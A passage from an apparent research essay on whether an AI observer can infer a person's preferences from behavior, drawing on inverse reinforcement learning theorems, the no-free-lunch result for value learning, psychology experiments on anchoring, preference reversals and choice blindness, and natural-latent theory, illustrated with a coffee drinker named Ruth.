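No kind of data in the table constrains the rewards for events that can't happen. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result in the last row, which looks like a complete solution, depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing every comparison many times.

Ambiguity about rewards that doesn't affect choices in one environment can affect them in another. Suppose the line at a café is short half the time. A reward of 1 for going there, whatever the line, produces the same choices as a reward of 2 when the line is short and 0 when it is long. If a new café always has a long line, the first reward function gives Ruth 1 for going and the second gives her 0, so they can imply different choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that where transition probabilities differ between the two environments, redistributing reward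 among outcomes without changing an action's average reward in the old environment can give that action any average reward in the new one. This ambiguity disappears if rewards can't depend on outcomes, though the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

Recent theorems extend these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when situations and actions vary continuously, the only ambiguity still comes from potential shaping and changes to rewards in circumstances with zero probability. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a person who responds to someone else's strategy. If Ruth's friend turns up at a café half the time, an observer can infer from Ruth's noisy choices how rewarding the café is on average, up to a constant. But an observer who never sees the friend change strategy can't work out how much Ruth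 enjoys being there alone.

### When the assumed rule is wrong

Nobody thinks that people follow the noisy-choice rule exactly, so it matters how inaccurate the rule can be before it leads to wrong conclusions about their preferences. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the reward inferred under a wrong rule "remains well defined" but need not be the person's own. If the behavior is possible under the assumed rule, the calculation contains no sign of the error.

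Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the assumed decision rule are tolerable. An observer assumes one rule while the person follows another, and the observer infers a reward function that would produce the observed policy under the assumed rule. The error is tolerable if this reward function is guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, to rank all policies in the same order.

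An observer who assumes perfect choice has no guarantee of identifying the best policies if the person follows any other rule. An observer who assumes noisy choice can still identify them as long as the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best action most often in every situation, whatever the exact probabilities. But the observer is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the person does follow the noisy-choice rule, though the noise level can differ from the one assumed. If Ruth's choices followed some other pattern, the observer might know her favorite drink but bring her the wrong substitute when it had sold out.

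The condition for identifying the best policies is easy to meet when a person's mistakes are random but hard to meet when the person has a bias. For example, if Ruth misjudged how coffee affects her sleep, she might regularly do what was worse for her in some situation. Her most frequent action there would then not be her best one, and the guarantee would fail.

Skalse and Abate also found that the standard rules offer no guarantee if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about how actions lead to outcomes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor needn't give a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what they expected in 2022. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for opposite rankings. If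 the discount factor is even slightly wrong, they can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they consider very large.

This is because rewards that cancel under one discount factor don't cancel under another. For example, a reward of 900 for entering a shop, followed one step later by a penalty of 1,000, adds up to zero at a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who assumes 0.9 could therefore include both in Ruth's reward function without changing her predicted behavior. If her discount factor is really 0.91, they add up to −10, which could outweigh everything she cares about.

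This is a worst case, and few people would attribute such rewards to Ruth. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding them might restore a guarantee, but note that the observer must then be sure not to exclude the true reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a similar problem for several people who share a reward function but differ in patience. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, the reward functions that fit may not include the true one. In its experiments, though, only a small range of discount factors fit the behavior of a large enough group, so the data could help correct the assumption.

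Small errors in the observed behavior can also cause large errors in the inferred reward function. Someone who chooses strong coffee 50.1% of the time and someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but the noisy-choice rule gives them opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that every rule under which behavior varies continuously with rewards has this problem. Confusing the two people does little harm if both are nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot if they have strong preferences and very high noise levels, and we can't tell from their choices which is true.

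By contrast, an error in the noise level is harmless in Skalse and Abate's analysis if everything else is right, because it only rescales the rewards. But they cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that a mistake about the available options can be catastrophic. If the shop had no dark roast and the observer didn't know, Ruth's purchase of a mild one would look like a preference for mild coffee.

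### Learning the biases too

An observer can try to infer a person's mistakes along with her preferences, instead of assuming that the mistakes are random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and may be inconsistent over time. The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and d in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and will switch to the $100 once the 30 days have passed. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this switch, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

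In one of the paper's examples, a woman sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch. Under the paper's model, either she chooses very noisily or she is naive and gave in to temptation. In another example, someone goes to the donut shop twice and the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts, while the paper's model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. That probability rises if the prior probability of very noisy choosing is lower.

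To make these inferences, Evans and colleagues had to specify the possible biases and assign a prior probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases. They also had to treat the pull of the donut shop as a bias and not as part of what the person wants. They tested the model against human judgment. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the person preferred the café rated temptation as the best explanation of the detour. This supports the model if people are good judges of each other's preferences, which Evans and colleagues assume but the experiment can't show.

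Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases instead of listing them. Their example is a graduate student who allows a month for a paper that she expects to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, but her behavior also fits someone who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later than she did. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, the process that turns preferences into actions, using simulated people with known biases who moved around a grid.

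Learning how a person plans from her behavior required two assumptions. The first was that she plans in the same way in similar environments, which still doesn't exclude someone who pursues the opposite of what she wants. The second was either that she is close to optimal or that the observer already knows her reward function in some of the tasks. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network used as the planner was less accurate than an exact calculation, and this outweighed the benefit of learning her biases, even when some of the rewards were known.

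Better networks may reduce this drawback, but they won't remove the need for the assumptions. An experimenter could try to supply known rewards by paying Ruth to play a game, assuming that she wants the money. The planner learned from the game would help explain her coffee purchases only if she had the same biases in both tasks, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people's biases probably differ between tasks.

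## The case that there is no stable preference to recover

Every method so far assumes that Ruth already has preferences when the observer starts watching. Many psychologists doubt this. They think people often have no ready answer when asked what they want, so they construct one from whatever the situation brings to mind. Ruth might say she likes her coffee strong after a cold walk, when she is thinking of warmth, and weak after a bad night, when she is thinking of sleep. Neither answer has to be a mistake, because she may have no underlying preference that it could get wrong.

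*Preference change through choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) accepts that people have stable preferences in some choices, and gives the example of a comedy sketch in which an inquisitor offers heretics "Cake or Death?" The example doesn't show how many ordinary choices also reflect stable preferences.

### Preference reversals

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles. In one pair, the safer gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. People often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants priced the riskier gamble higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

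Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to the two tasks drawing attention to different things. Someone setting a price starts from the amount she could win and doesn't adjust enough for the odds, while someone choosing gives the odds more weight. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, using real money and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted.

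An observer who sees only choices and an observer who sees only prices will therefore infer opposite rankings of the gambles. Slovic came to think that neither task is a better guide to what people want, though one could still say that people truly prefer the safer gamble and are biased when they set prices, or the other way round.

### The inner rational agent

Behavioral economists usually treat a biased choice as a true preference plus an error, and try to recover the preference by removing the error. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this "preference purification" in a 2016 paper. They argued that it models a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes, and that psychology gives no reason to think this inner agent exists.

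Suppose someone in a cafeteria chooses cake when cake is at the front of the display and fruit when fruit is at the front. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, she might feel more like cake when she sees it first. If she does, that feeling is not an error of reasoning, and correcting her errors would not stop her choice from depending on the display. An economist who says that one of the two choices is her true preference is assuming that true preferences don't depend on the display, which is the point in dispute.

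The critique is weaker when a person is wrong about a fact. An economist can ask, for example, what the worker who put her savings into her employer's stock would do if she understood the risk. But what she would do may still depend on how someone explains the risk to her.

Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires. He asks whether Anna Karenina really wanted to die when she threw herself under the train. She is a character in a novel, so there is no fact about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks a real Anna who survived would be in much the same position, and her explanation would be one more interpretation of her own behavior. On his account, people seem consistent because each new thought builds on memories of earlier ones.

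He compares this to vision. We seem to see a whole room in detail, although the eye picks up fine detail only near the center of our gaze. Whenever we check a corner of the room, the detail is there, so we assume we had it in mind all along. Similarly, we can nearly always produce an opinion when asked, and we assume we already held it.

A weaker claim than Chater's would be enough to cast doubt on whether observers can recover preferences, and it would be easier to establish. Ruth could make up her answer each time she is asked and still always give the same one, because weak coffee always tastes watery to her. She would then have a stable disposition that an observer could find, whether or not her brain stores it as a preference.

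### Arbitrary prices, sensible comparisons

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people know what ordinary goods are worth to them. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest numbers to the fifth with the highest.

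| Product | Average price, lowest numbers | Average price, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

The number, or "anchor", roughly tripled what students would pay, but it didn't change how they ranked the products. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness".

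They suggest that a student starts with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the average wine. If her number is 25, she could answer yes or no when asked whether she would pay $25. But if she says yes, her later answers have to be consistent with that choice, so she must value the rare wine at more than $25. They call this imprinting. Someone who remembered all her earlier choices and stayed consistent with them would satisfy every test of rational preference, even though the first choice was arbitrary.

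A student might also not know the shop price of a keyboard, and it makes sense not to pay much more than that. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues switched to an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price and which people can sample before they decide. They asked some participants whether they would hypothetically listen to it again for 10¢, and asked others the same question about 50¢. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept, which averaged 40¢ in the 10¢ group and 60¢ in the 50¢ group. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer, in about the same proportions, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

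In a smaller experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds and considered a different sum before pricing each one. If they had treated the sums as information, the order should have made no difference. But for the third sound, students whose sums had gone from 90¢ down to 10¢ asked for 63¢, while those whose sums had gone from 10¢ up to 90¢ asked for 45¢. The first sum still affected their price more than the latest one did, although the first had concerned a different sound.

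### How well the anchoring results hold up

Later attempts to anchor people's valuations have had mixed results. In *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019), Yoon, Fong and Dimoka call the replications for consumer products inconsistent and mention a direct replication that failed. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported that they failed to replicate the original work. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), Uri, Joe and Leif replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones.

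Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is the largest review of anchoring, covering 2,601 measured effects on many kinds of judgment. On average, high and low anchors moved people's answers apart by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. But it also found evidence that the effect is smaller, or absent, when the anchor is a random number or when people have a financial incentive.

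People may not regard their social security digits as random. In one experiment, about a third of the participants said they had thought the digits informative. In another, 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die to generate a price, then named the least they would accept for a bottle of wine. The rolled price had no detectable effect on their answers. The fifth of participants with the highest rolls asked for only 7% more than the fifth with the lowest.

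So it is doubtful that a plainly meaningless number can change what people will pay for something familiar. A number that looks like a hint still can, which is some evidence that people don't have a precise price in mind. It is weaker evidence against stable preferences, since someone can like wine a great deal without knowing what a bottle should cost.

### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 students pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. According to the textbook *Thinking and Intelligence* (UCF Pressbooks), the students noticed only 13% of the swaps at once and later voiced some suspicion about roughly another 10%.

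In most cases, then, people defended a choice they hadn't made. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons they gave for swapped and genuine choices did not differ significantly in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tried the trick in a supermarket, where shoppers compared two jams or two teas. The experimenters secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers sampled their choice again and explained it.

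Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked whether the swaps also affect later choices. The group's own *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) reports that people come to prefer the face they originally rejected. This fits the idea that people work out what they like partly from what they believe they chose. It isn't clear how long the change lasts. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe the earlier evidence as covering only the seconds after the choice.

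Some people may notice the swap and keep quiet. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants reported more of the swaps when given signs that the experimenter was unreliable. In other recent work, people's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported anything, which suggests that they registered some part of the mismatch. However, a comparison of autistic and non-autistic participants found no sign that social pressure explains choice blindness. If silent detection is common, the 13% figure greatly understates how well people know their own choices. It would still be odd that they so fluently explain a choice they didn't make.

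### What construction does to redundancy

If the situation creates the preference, then observing a person in one situation may reveal little about what they want in another. Suppose Ruth's coffee preference is fixed in the shop and fixed at her friend's house, but the two match only with probability 0.8. After watching fifteen purchases in the shop, an observer would know almost exactly what she wants there. The observer would still have at least 0.72 bits of uncertainty about what she wants at her friend's house, even after a thousand purchases. If the two preferences were unrelated, the full bit would remain.

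Preference reversals are an extreme case. In a preference reversal, a person chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Collecting more choices would only make an observer more confident of a ranking that the prices contradict.

The observer could instead collect choices from many situations and treat the effect of each situation as noise. By the earlier averaging argument, two large groups of choices would then agree about what Ruth tends to want. But that tendency would partly depend on the mix of situations observed. If Ruth wants strong coffee in company and weak coffee alone, observers who mostly see her at parties will all conclude that she likes it strong.

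### What construction does to mediation

Imprinting causes a different problem. Suppose Ruth starts out indifferent between two roasts, picks one at random, and repeats her first choice the next time with probability 0.9. She had no prior preference that could explain why the two choices tend to agree. Given that indifference, the choices still share 0.53 bits of information, which is the mediation error.

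The sound experiments provide direct evidence of such an effect. In one, 90 students priced three lengths of the sound, some from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest, so both groups priced the 300-second sound second. On average, students asked for $5.56 for it if they had just priced the shorter sound and $3.65 if they had just priced the longer one. Because the order was unrelated to what the students wanted beforehand, the earlier answer must have shaped the later one.

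Showing that a choice has changed a preference is difficult. In the usual experiment, people rate some items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed. Ruth might slightly prefer one of two coffees but give them the same rating by accident. She would then probably choose the one she prefers and rate it higher next time. Her choice and second rating would agree because both depend on the same latent, her unchanged preference, so mediation could hold perfectly.

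One solution is to make the choice uninformative. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which people believed they were choosing between options that flashed by too quickly to see, but the options were dummies. People later gave higher ratings to what they thought they had chosen, but not when they believed a computer had chosen it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) reviewed the experiments that avoid Chen and Risen's problem and reached the conclusion in their title, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. However, *Does choice change preferences?* reports a large preregistered experiment that found no support for the effect. It used gambles for real money, with one option clearly better so that the experimenters could steer the first choice. Choosing may therefore change ratings of faces or holidays more readily than it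 changes decisions about money.

Imprinting can also produce an exact natural latent. If Ruth made her first choice at random and always repeated it, an observer who arrived after the first purchase would find a one-bit latent but could not tell from her purchases that it began as a coin toss.

### Discovered preferences

Charles Plott, who had failed to make the reversals go away, later proposed that people do have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. He published this idea, the discovered preference hypothesis, in 1996. In his view, people respond impulsively at first, but with repetition, incentives and feedback, their choices come to reflect what they want. The odd results would then come from testing people before they have had enough practice.

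This account and imprinting both predict that experienced people will give stable answers, but they differ on whether people with different starting points will converge. An arbitrary anchor should wear off if people are discovering a preference they already have, and last if they are only staying consistent with their first answer.

The sound experiments support imprinting. Ariely and colleagues also ran an auction in which 53 students competed to be paid for listening to the sound. Bids converged within each group, but bids in high-anchor groups didn't move toward those in low-anchor groups. The average payment was 59¢ in the high-anchor groups and 8¢ in the low-anchor groups. Trading also brought the Amsterdam participants' valuations of wine closer to those of the people they traded with. People may therefore learn from markets what others will pay without learning what they themselves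 want. A defender of Plott could fairly answer that 25 minutes of listening to an unpleasant noise is very little experience.

According to Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), most researchers hold the middle position that people construct preferences when something is new to them. Ruth has drunk coffee for decades, so her taste for it should be much steadier than the price a student puts on an unfamiliar sound. Experimenters also tend to study choices between options that are new or nearly equal, because those choices are the easiest to influence. If the choice were whom to marry or whether to have children, few people would defend the wrong option after a conjuring trick or change their minds after looking at their social security number.

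Even the imprinting account leaves a stable range of acceptable prices. A student whose range for a bottle of wine is $5 to $30 will refuse to pay $500, whatever her number is. That range existed before she was asked, and an observer could recover it, though it is less precise than a single price.

The coherence that remains despite an arbitrary anchor may matter too. In the sound experiments, the anchor changed all of a person's prices in about the same proportion. Multiplying every price by the same number doesn't change their order, so an observer could still tell which of two sounds she would rather avoid. In the 90-student experiment, people with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low ones for $3.55, but the anchor had no detectable effect on how they ranked the sound's annoyance against ten other nuisances, such as just missing a bus.

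But an assistant often needs to know how much of one thing a person would give up for another, and these trade-offs seem less stable. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar or hear the sound for one minute, and asked others the same question with three minutes. When the researchers varied the length of the sound, the first group preferred it to the drink up to an average of 82 seconds and the second up to 162. In Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even though they had sampled it.

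### Values in how a person divides up the options

A person might also have a lasting value that doesn't appear in how she rates anything. Sara Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and that part of what she values survives in how she divides up her options.

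Aronowitz argues that these divisions are part of a person's values, because her current rewards don't determine them and they have understandable causes of their own. A designer might give a robot the goal of escaping from mazes and then work out which features of a maze it should represent. Aronowitz accepts that the robot's divisions would only reflect that goal, since anyone who knew the goal could derive them. In people, the divisions also depend on language, culture and personal history. For example, French tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German doesn't, and French speakers watching a video are more likely than German speakers to judge that a new event has begun at that point.

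The evidence supports only some of this. The French and German speakers show that people's divisions don't come only from their rewards, but nobody would infer that French speakers care more about changes of direction. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether abandoned values survive in this way, though she thinks they would, because memory updates slowly. Masha's question might also be just a habit.

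Her other argument concerns how people should change. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but his brother does, and Zaid spends so much time with him that he starts to sort his own options by how they affect birds. If divisions are part of what a person values, Zaid has some reason to start caring about birds explicitly. Otherwise, he has just picked up an unhelpful way of thinking. Aronowitz isn't sure that people will share her view of this case.

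An observer who ignores Masha's question will misread her, whether or not the question counts as a value. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a list of situations and actions before it can assign rewards, and the researcher usually supplies it. If the researcher sorts Masha's lunches into spicy and mild, her choices may look random, even though she settled the same question the same way every day.

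## Whether a unique latent in behavior would be the person's preferences

Suppose that Ruth's taste in coffee is stable and that her behavior contains a natural latent. Any observer whose own latent accounts for the connections in her behavior could then work out the natural latent. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that none of these observers can tell from her behavior alone what she wants. Both claims can hold because they concern different steps. Natural latent theory covers the step from separate pieces of behavior to something stable that they have in common, while Armstrong and Mindermann start with the whole policy and ask which reward function produced it.

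The closest earlier discussion of the connection seems to be *The Pointers Problem*, which considers how to direct a machine toward what a person values. It describes the common hope that a machine could learn to model a person's utility function, beliefs and irrationality separately, then combine the utility function with better beliefs and decisions. It treats Armstrong's result as one obstacle to that hope, and its author also doubts that values and beliefs are so distinct. The derivation below starts from the published theorems, but neither Wentworth and Lorell nor Armstrong and Mindermann combine them this way. Their papers also don't include the tea and coffee example or the account of biases.

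### Why the same policy gives the same latent

A planner p and a reward function R together produce a policy π, and the policy produces behavior. We can allow some random errors, provided that they don't depend on p or R once the policy is fixed. Divide the behavior into two groups, X₁ and X₂, whose random errors are independent of each other. Then:

(p, R) → π → (X₁, X₂).

The policy mediates between the two groups. If Λ is an exact natural latent over the two groups, the theorem about mediators implies that the policy determines Λ. Two people with the same policy therefore have the same value of Λ, however different their planners and reward functions are. For example, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves Λ unchanged.

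Allowing for approximation doesn't help much. The information that Λ carries about the reward function, beyond what X₁ already carries, satisfies

I(Λ; R | X₁) ≤ H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red.

A latent with a small redundancy error is therefore nearly a summary of behavior, and a summary can't contain information that the behavior doesn't.

The uniqueness theorem also doesn't determine which preference each value of a latent represents. Suppose Alice assumes that people pursue what they want, while Bob assumes that they pursue the opposite. Both predict that a certain customer will keep ordering tea. Alice's latent has the value "wants tea" for this customer, and Bob's has the value "wants coffee". Each latent determines the other, so the two are isomorphic, as natural latent theory requires. But Alice would give the customer tea as a present, while Bob would give her coffee.

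The two theorems are therefore consistent. Natural latent theory can show that a person's behavioral type, which is whatever her separate choices reveal in common, is unique. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this type doesn't determine her reward function.

Opposite rewards can explain the same action without anyone being perverse, and without an assumption that sounds as absurd as Bob's. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player holds a very strong hand that loses only if her opponent has both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be trying to lose to flatter him, taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Even watching her play when she knew his cards might not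 settle which one she has, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret what other people do.

### Tea and coffee

An example with invented numbers shows how much the type and the reward can differ. Half the people in a population want tea and half want coffee. Most people's planners maximize their reward, but a fraction q of each group have planners that minimize it. Each person chooses a drink twice and makes no random errors.

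Everyone makes the same choice both times, so "chooses tea" is an exact natural latent. Either choice reveals it, and once we know it, neither choice provides further information about the other.

What the person wants is a different variable. After one choice, an observer is still unsure whether the person is a maximizer or a minimizer, so the redundancy error is

H(R | X₁) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

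The mediation error is the same. If we know that someone wants tea, we can tell from her first choice whether she is a minimizer, and therefore what her second choice will be.

| Share who are minimizers | Redundancy error of the reward (bits) | Mediation error of the reward (bits) | Chance that someone who chooses tea wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 90% |
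| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If both planners are equally common, the reward fails each condition by a full bit, the maximum for a one-bit variable here. If 1% of people are minimizers, the reward is close to being a natural latent. It is just as close if 99% are minimizers, but then nearly everyone who chooses tea wants coffee. So even when the reward nearly meets both conditions, we can't infer it from the latent without knowing which value of the latent corresponds to which reward.

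In every row, half the population chooses tea twice and the other half chooses coffee twice. No amount of this data favors one row over another, so the observer must rely entirely on a prior over planners to choose between them.

Knowing something about rewards would also help. If the observer knew that 70% of people wanted tea and saw 66% choose it, they could work out that 10% were minimizers, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. But they would then be assuming something about rewards instead of planners. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes the same circularity, in which learning what an agent prefers requires assumptions about how rational it is, and vice versa.

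One might object that someone who "minimizes her reward for coffee" just wants tea, and that the difference is only in the wording. This is reasonable for a computer program, since the programmer could have named the number "cost" instead of "reward", but it is less convincing for people. A shy guest might order coffee all her life because everybody else does and she doesn't like to ask for tea. She might even say that coffee is fine. If we define her preference by her behavior, she prefers coffee, even if she would enjoy tea more. That definition rules out the possibility that a person consistently makes the same mistake.

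The example generalizes. Because the reward function affects behavior only through the policy,

H(R | X₁) ≥ H(R | π).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the reward function that remains for someone who knows the whole policy. Collecting more behavior can lower the redundancy error toward this level but not below it. In the earlier example of two cups a day, if all 16 reward functions and all planners are equally likely, H(R | π) is 4 bits, which is the entire uncertainty about the reward function. The reward can be a good natural latent only if H(R | π) is small, which depends on the prior over planners.

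This also gives a way to measure how much an observer has to assume. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* accepts that some assumptions are unavoidable and says the key question is how many. If each person is equally likely to be a maximizer or a minimizer, independently of everyone else, an observer of a thousand people is missing a thousand bits. Only one bit is missing if the observer knows that everyone has the same planner but not which one, because learning that people try to get what they want would then settle all thousand cases.

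### Biases that average out and biases that remain

Few people consistently pursue the opposite of what they want, but the same reasoning applies to biases, which most people have. The important factor is how widely a bias affects a person's behavior.

If a display tempts people into buying the wrong coffee in one shop but has no effect elsewhere, the mistake averages out over many shops, like Ruth's independent errors earlier. But suppose that 20% of people have a bias that reverses their choice in every shop. An observer who watched someone in a thousand shops would still have 0.72 bits of uncertainty about what she wants. The choices would still contain an excellent natural latent, but it would be the person's preference as altered by her bias.

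The two conditions pick out whatever lasts, and a bias can last as long as a preference. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, part of a physical system's state almost certainly stays the same over some period while time thoroughly scrambles the rest. The part that lasts should be an approximate natural latent between the start and end of the period. Over a month, Ruth's mood and hunger get scrambled, but her tastes last, as do her habits, false beliefs and impatience.

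For example, the latent can mix what a person values with how patient she is. Suppose half of a population value fitness, half are patient, and the two traits are independent. Someone goes to the gym regularly exactly when she values fitness and is patient enough to wait for the benefits. "Goes regularly" is then an exact natural latent between one year's attendance and the next. Everyone who goes values fitness, but so do a third of those who don't go, who are too impatient to wait for the benefits. As a latent, valuing fitness therefore has a redundancy error of 0.69 bits and a mediation error of 0.5 bits.

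Watching a wider range of behavior helps somewhat. If each year's record also includes choices between money now and money later that reveal who is patient, the natural latent expands to include patience. The observer can then tell whether each patient person values fitness. But impatient people never go to the gym, whether or not they value fitness, so an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty remains. Seeing what an impatient person would do if fitness came immediately could remove that too.

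Even then, the observer would have to decide whether impatience is a bias or a preference. One economist might count it as a bias that prevents people from getting what they want. Another might say that impatient people want fitness less when it comes later. Both would make the same predictions. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* says that no simple definition can separate biases from preferences unless it connects with human judgment. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* points out that a model that avoids such judgment by treating all behavior as optimal would have to find some intrinsic value in lottery tickets and in driving without a seatbelt. A person who buys a ticket every week has a stable disposition to do so, which could be as good a natural latent as Ruth's taste in coffee.

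A bias that everyone has to the same degree causes a different problem. Because it doesn't vary, it creates no correlations, and the latent won't include it. Suppose everyone overestimates by the same amount how much an evening coffee will disturb their sleep. An observer who didn't know about the bias could still rank people correctly by how much they like evening coffee, but would underestimate how much each of them likes it. The last row of the tea and coffee table is the extreme case, in which the reward is an exact natural latent and an observer who assumes that people maximize their rewards gets every person's preferences wrong.

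What counts as lasting also depends on the length of time considered. A person's hunger may be a natural latent between two bites of a meal, but between two months the latent is probably her tastes, and between two decades perhaps only her temperament. Each would be unique for its own division of her behavior, but the theorem doesn't determine which division to use. *The AI is the model* argues that a person is a collection of atoms in which we see desires only at a suitable level of abstraction, and that no single level is correct. It concludes that there is no one true utility function to assign to a person. The latents at different levels could all be real, but someone would still have to decide which one an assistant should serve when a hungry dieter asks for cake.

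### What agreement between observers shows

Observers often agree about what someone wants. Ruth's friends would all say that she likes strong coffee, and so would Ruth. This agreement could be evidence that her preference is a natural latent they have all found.

Wentworth and Lorell give some reasons to expect this kind of convergence. A system that predicts one thing from another, but can pass along only limited information, benefits from using the smallest variable that mediates between them. A system that must not depend on any one input benefits from tracking information that appears in all of them. A natural latent fits both descriptions. They also suggest that people can communicate by attaching words to natural latents, and "likes strong coffee" might be an example. *The natural abstraction hypothesis* reports Wentworth's rough test for such concepts, which is whether people can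 usually tell what you mean from a few examples without a definition. Human values seem to pass it reasonably well.

Armstrong and Mindermann explain the agreement differently. Their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so people who agree about Ruth's preferences must be using shared priors that they didn't get from observation. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* says that evolution gave people these priors, which are very similar assumptions about their own and each other's rationality. If so, Ruth's agreement with her friends isn't independent evidence that they are right about her preferences, because she interprets herself with the same assumptions.

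By the derivation above, both explanations can be right about different things. A natural latent could explain why Ruth's friends agree about what she will order, but not, by itself, why they all take her order as a sign of what she wants rather than what she dislikes. That requires a shared assumption, though possibly a very small one, like the single bit that settled a thousand cases.

Giving observers two tasks could test how much of the agreement depends on shared assumptions. They would predict what Ruth will order next and choose, as a gift, the drink they think would please her most. Agreeing on the predictions requires only good models of her behavior, while agreeing on the gift also requires compatible assumptions about her planner. The test would be most useful with observers who predict her orders equally well but have little background in common. If they agreed about her next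 order but chose different gifts, the friends' agreement about what she wants would probably come from shared priors. If they also chose the same gift, either a natural latent is closely tied to what people mean by wanting, or even people with very different upbringings share the relevant priors.

A language model would be a poor observer for this test if its training data included human judgments about what people want, since it could have learned our priors from them. A system that had learned only from records of behavior would be better. But it would need some instruction about what "please her" means, and that instruction could easily contain the assumption the test is meant to detect.

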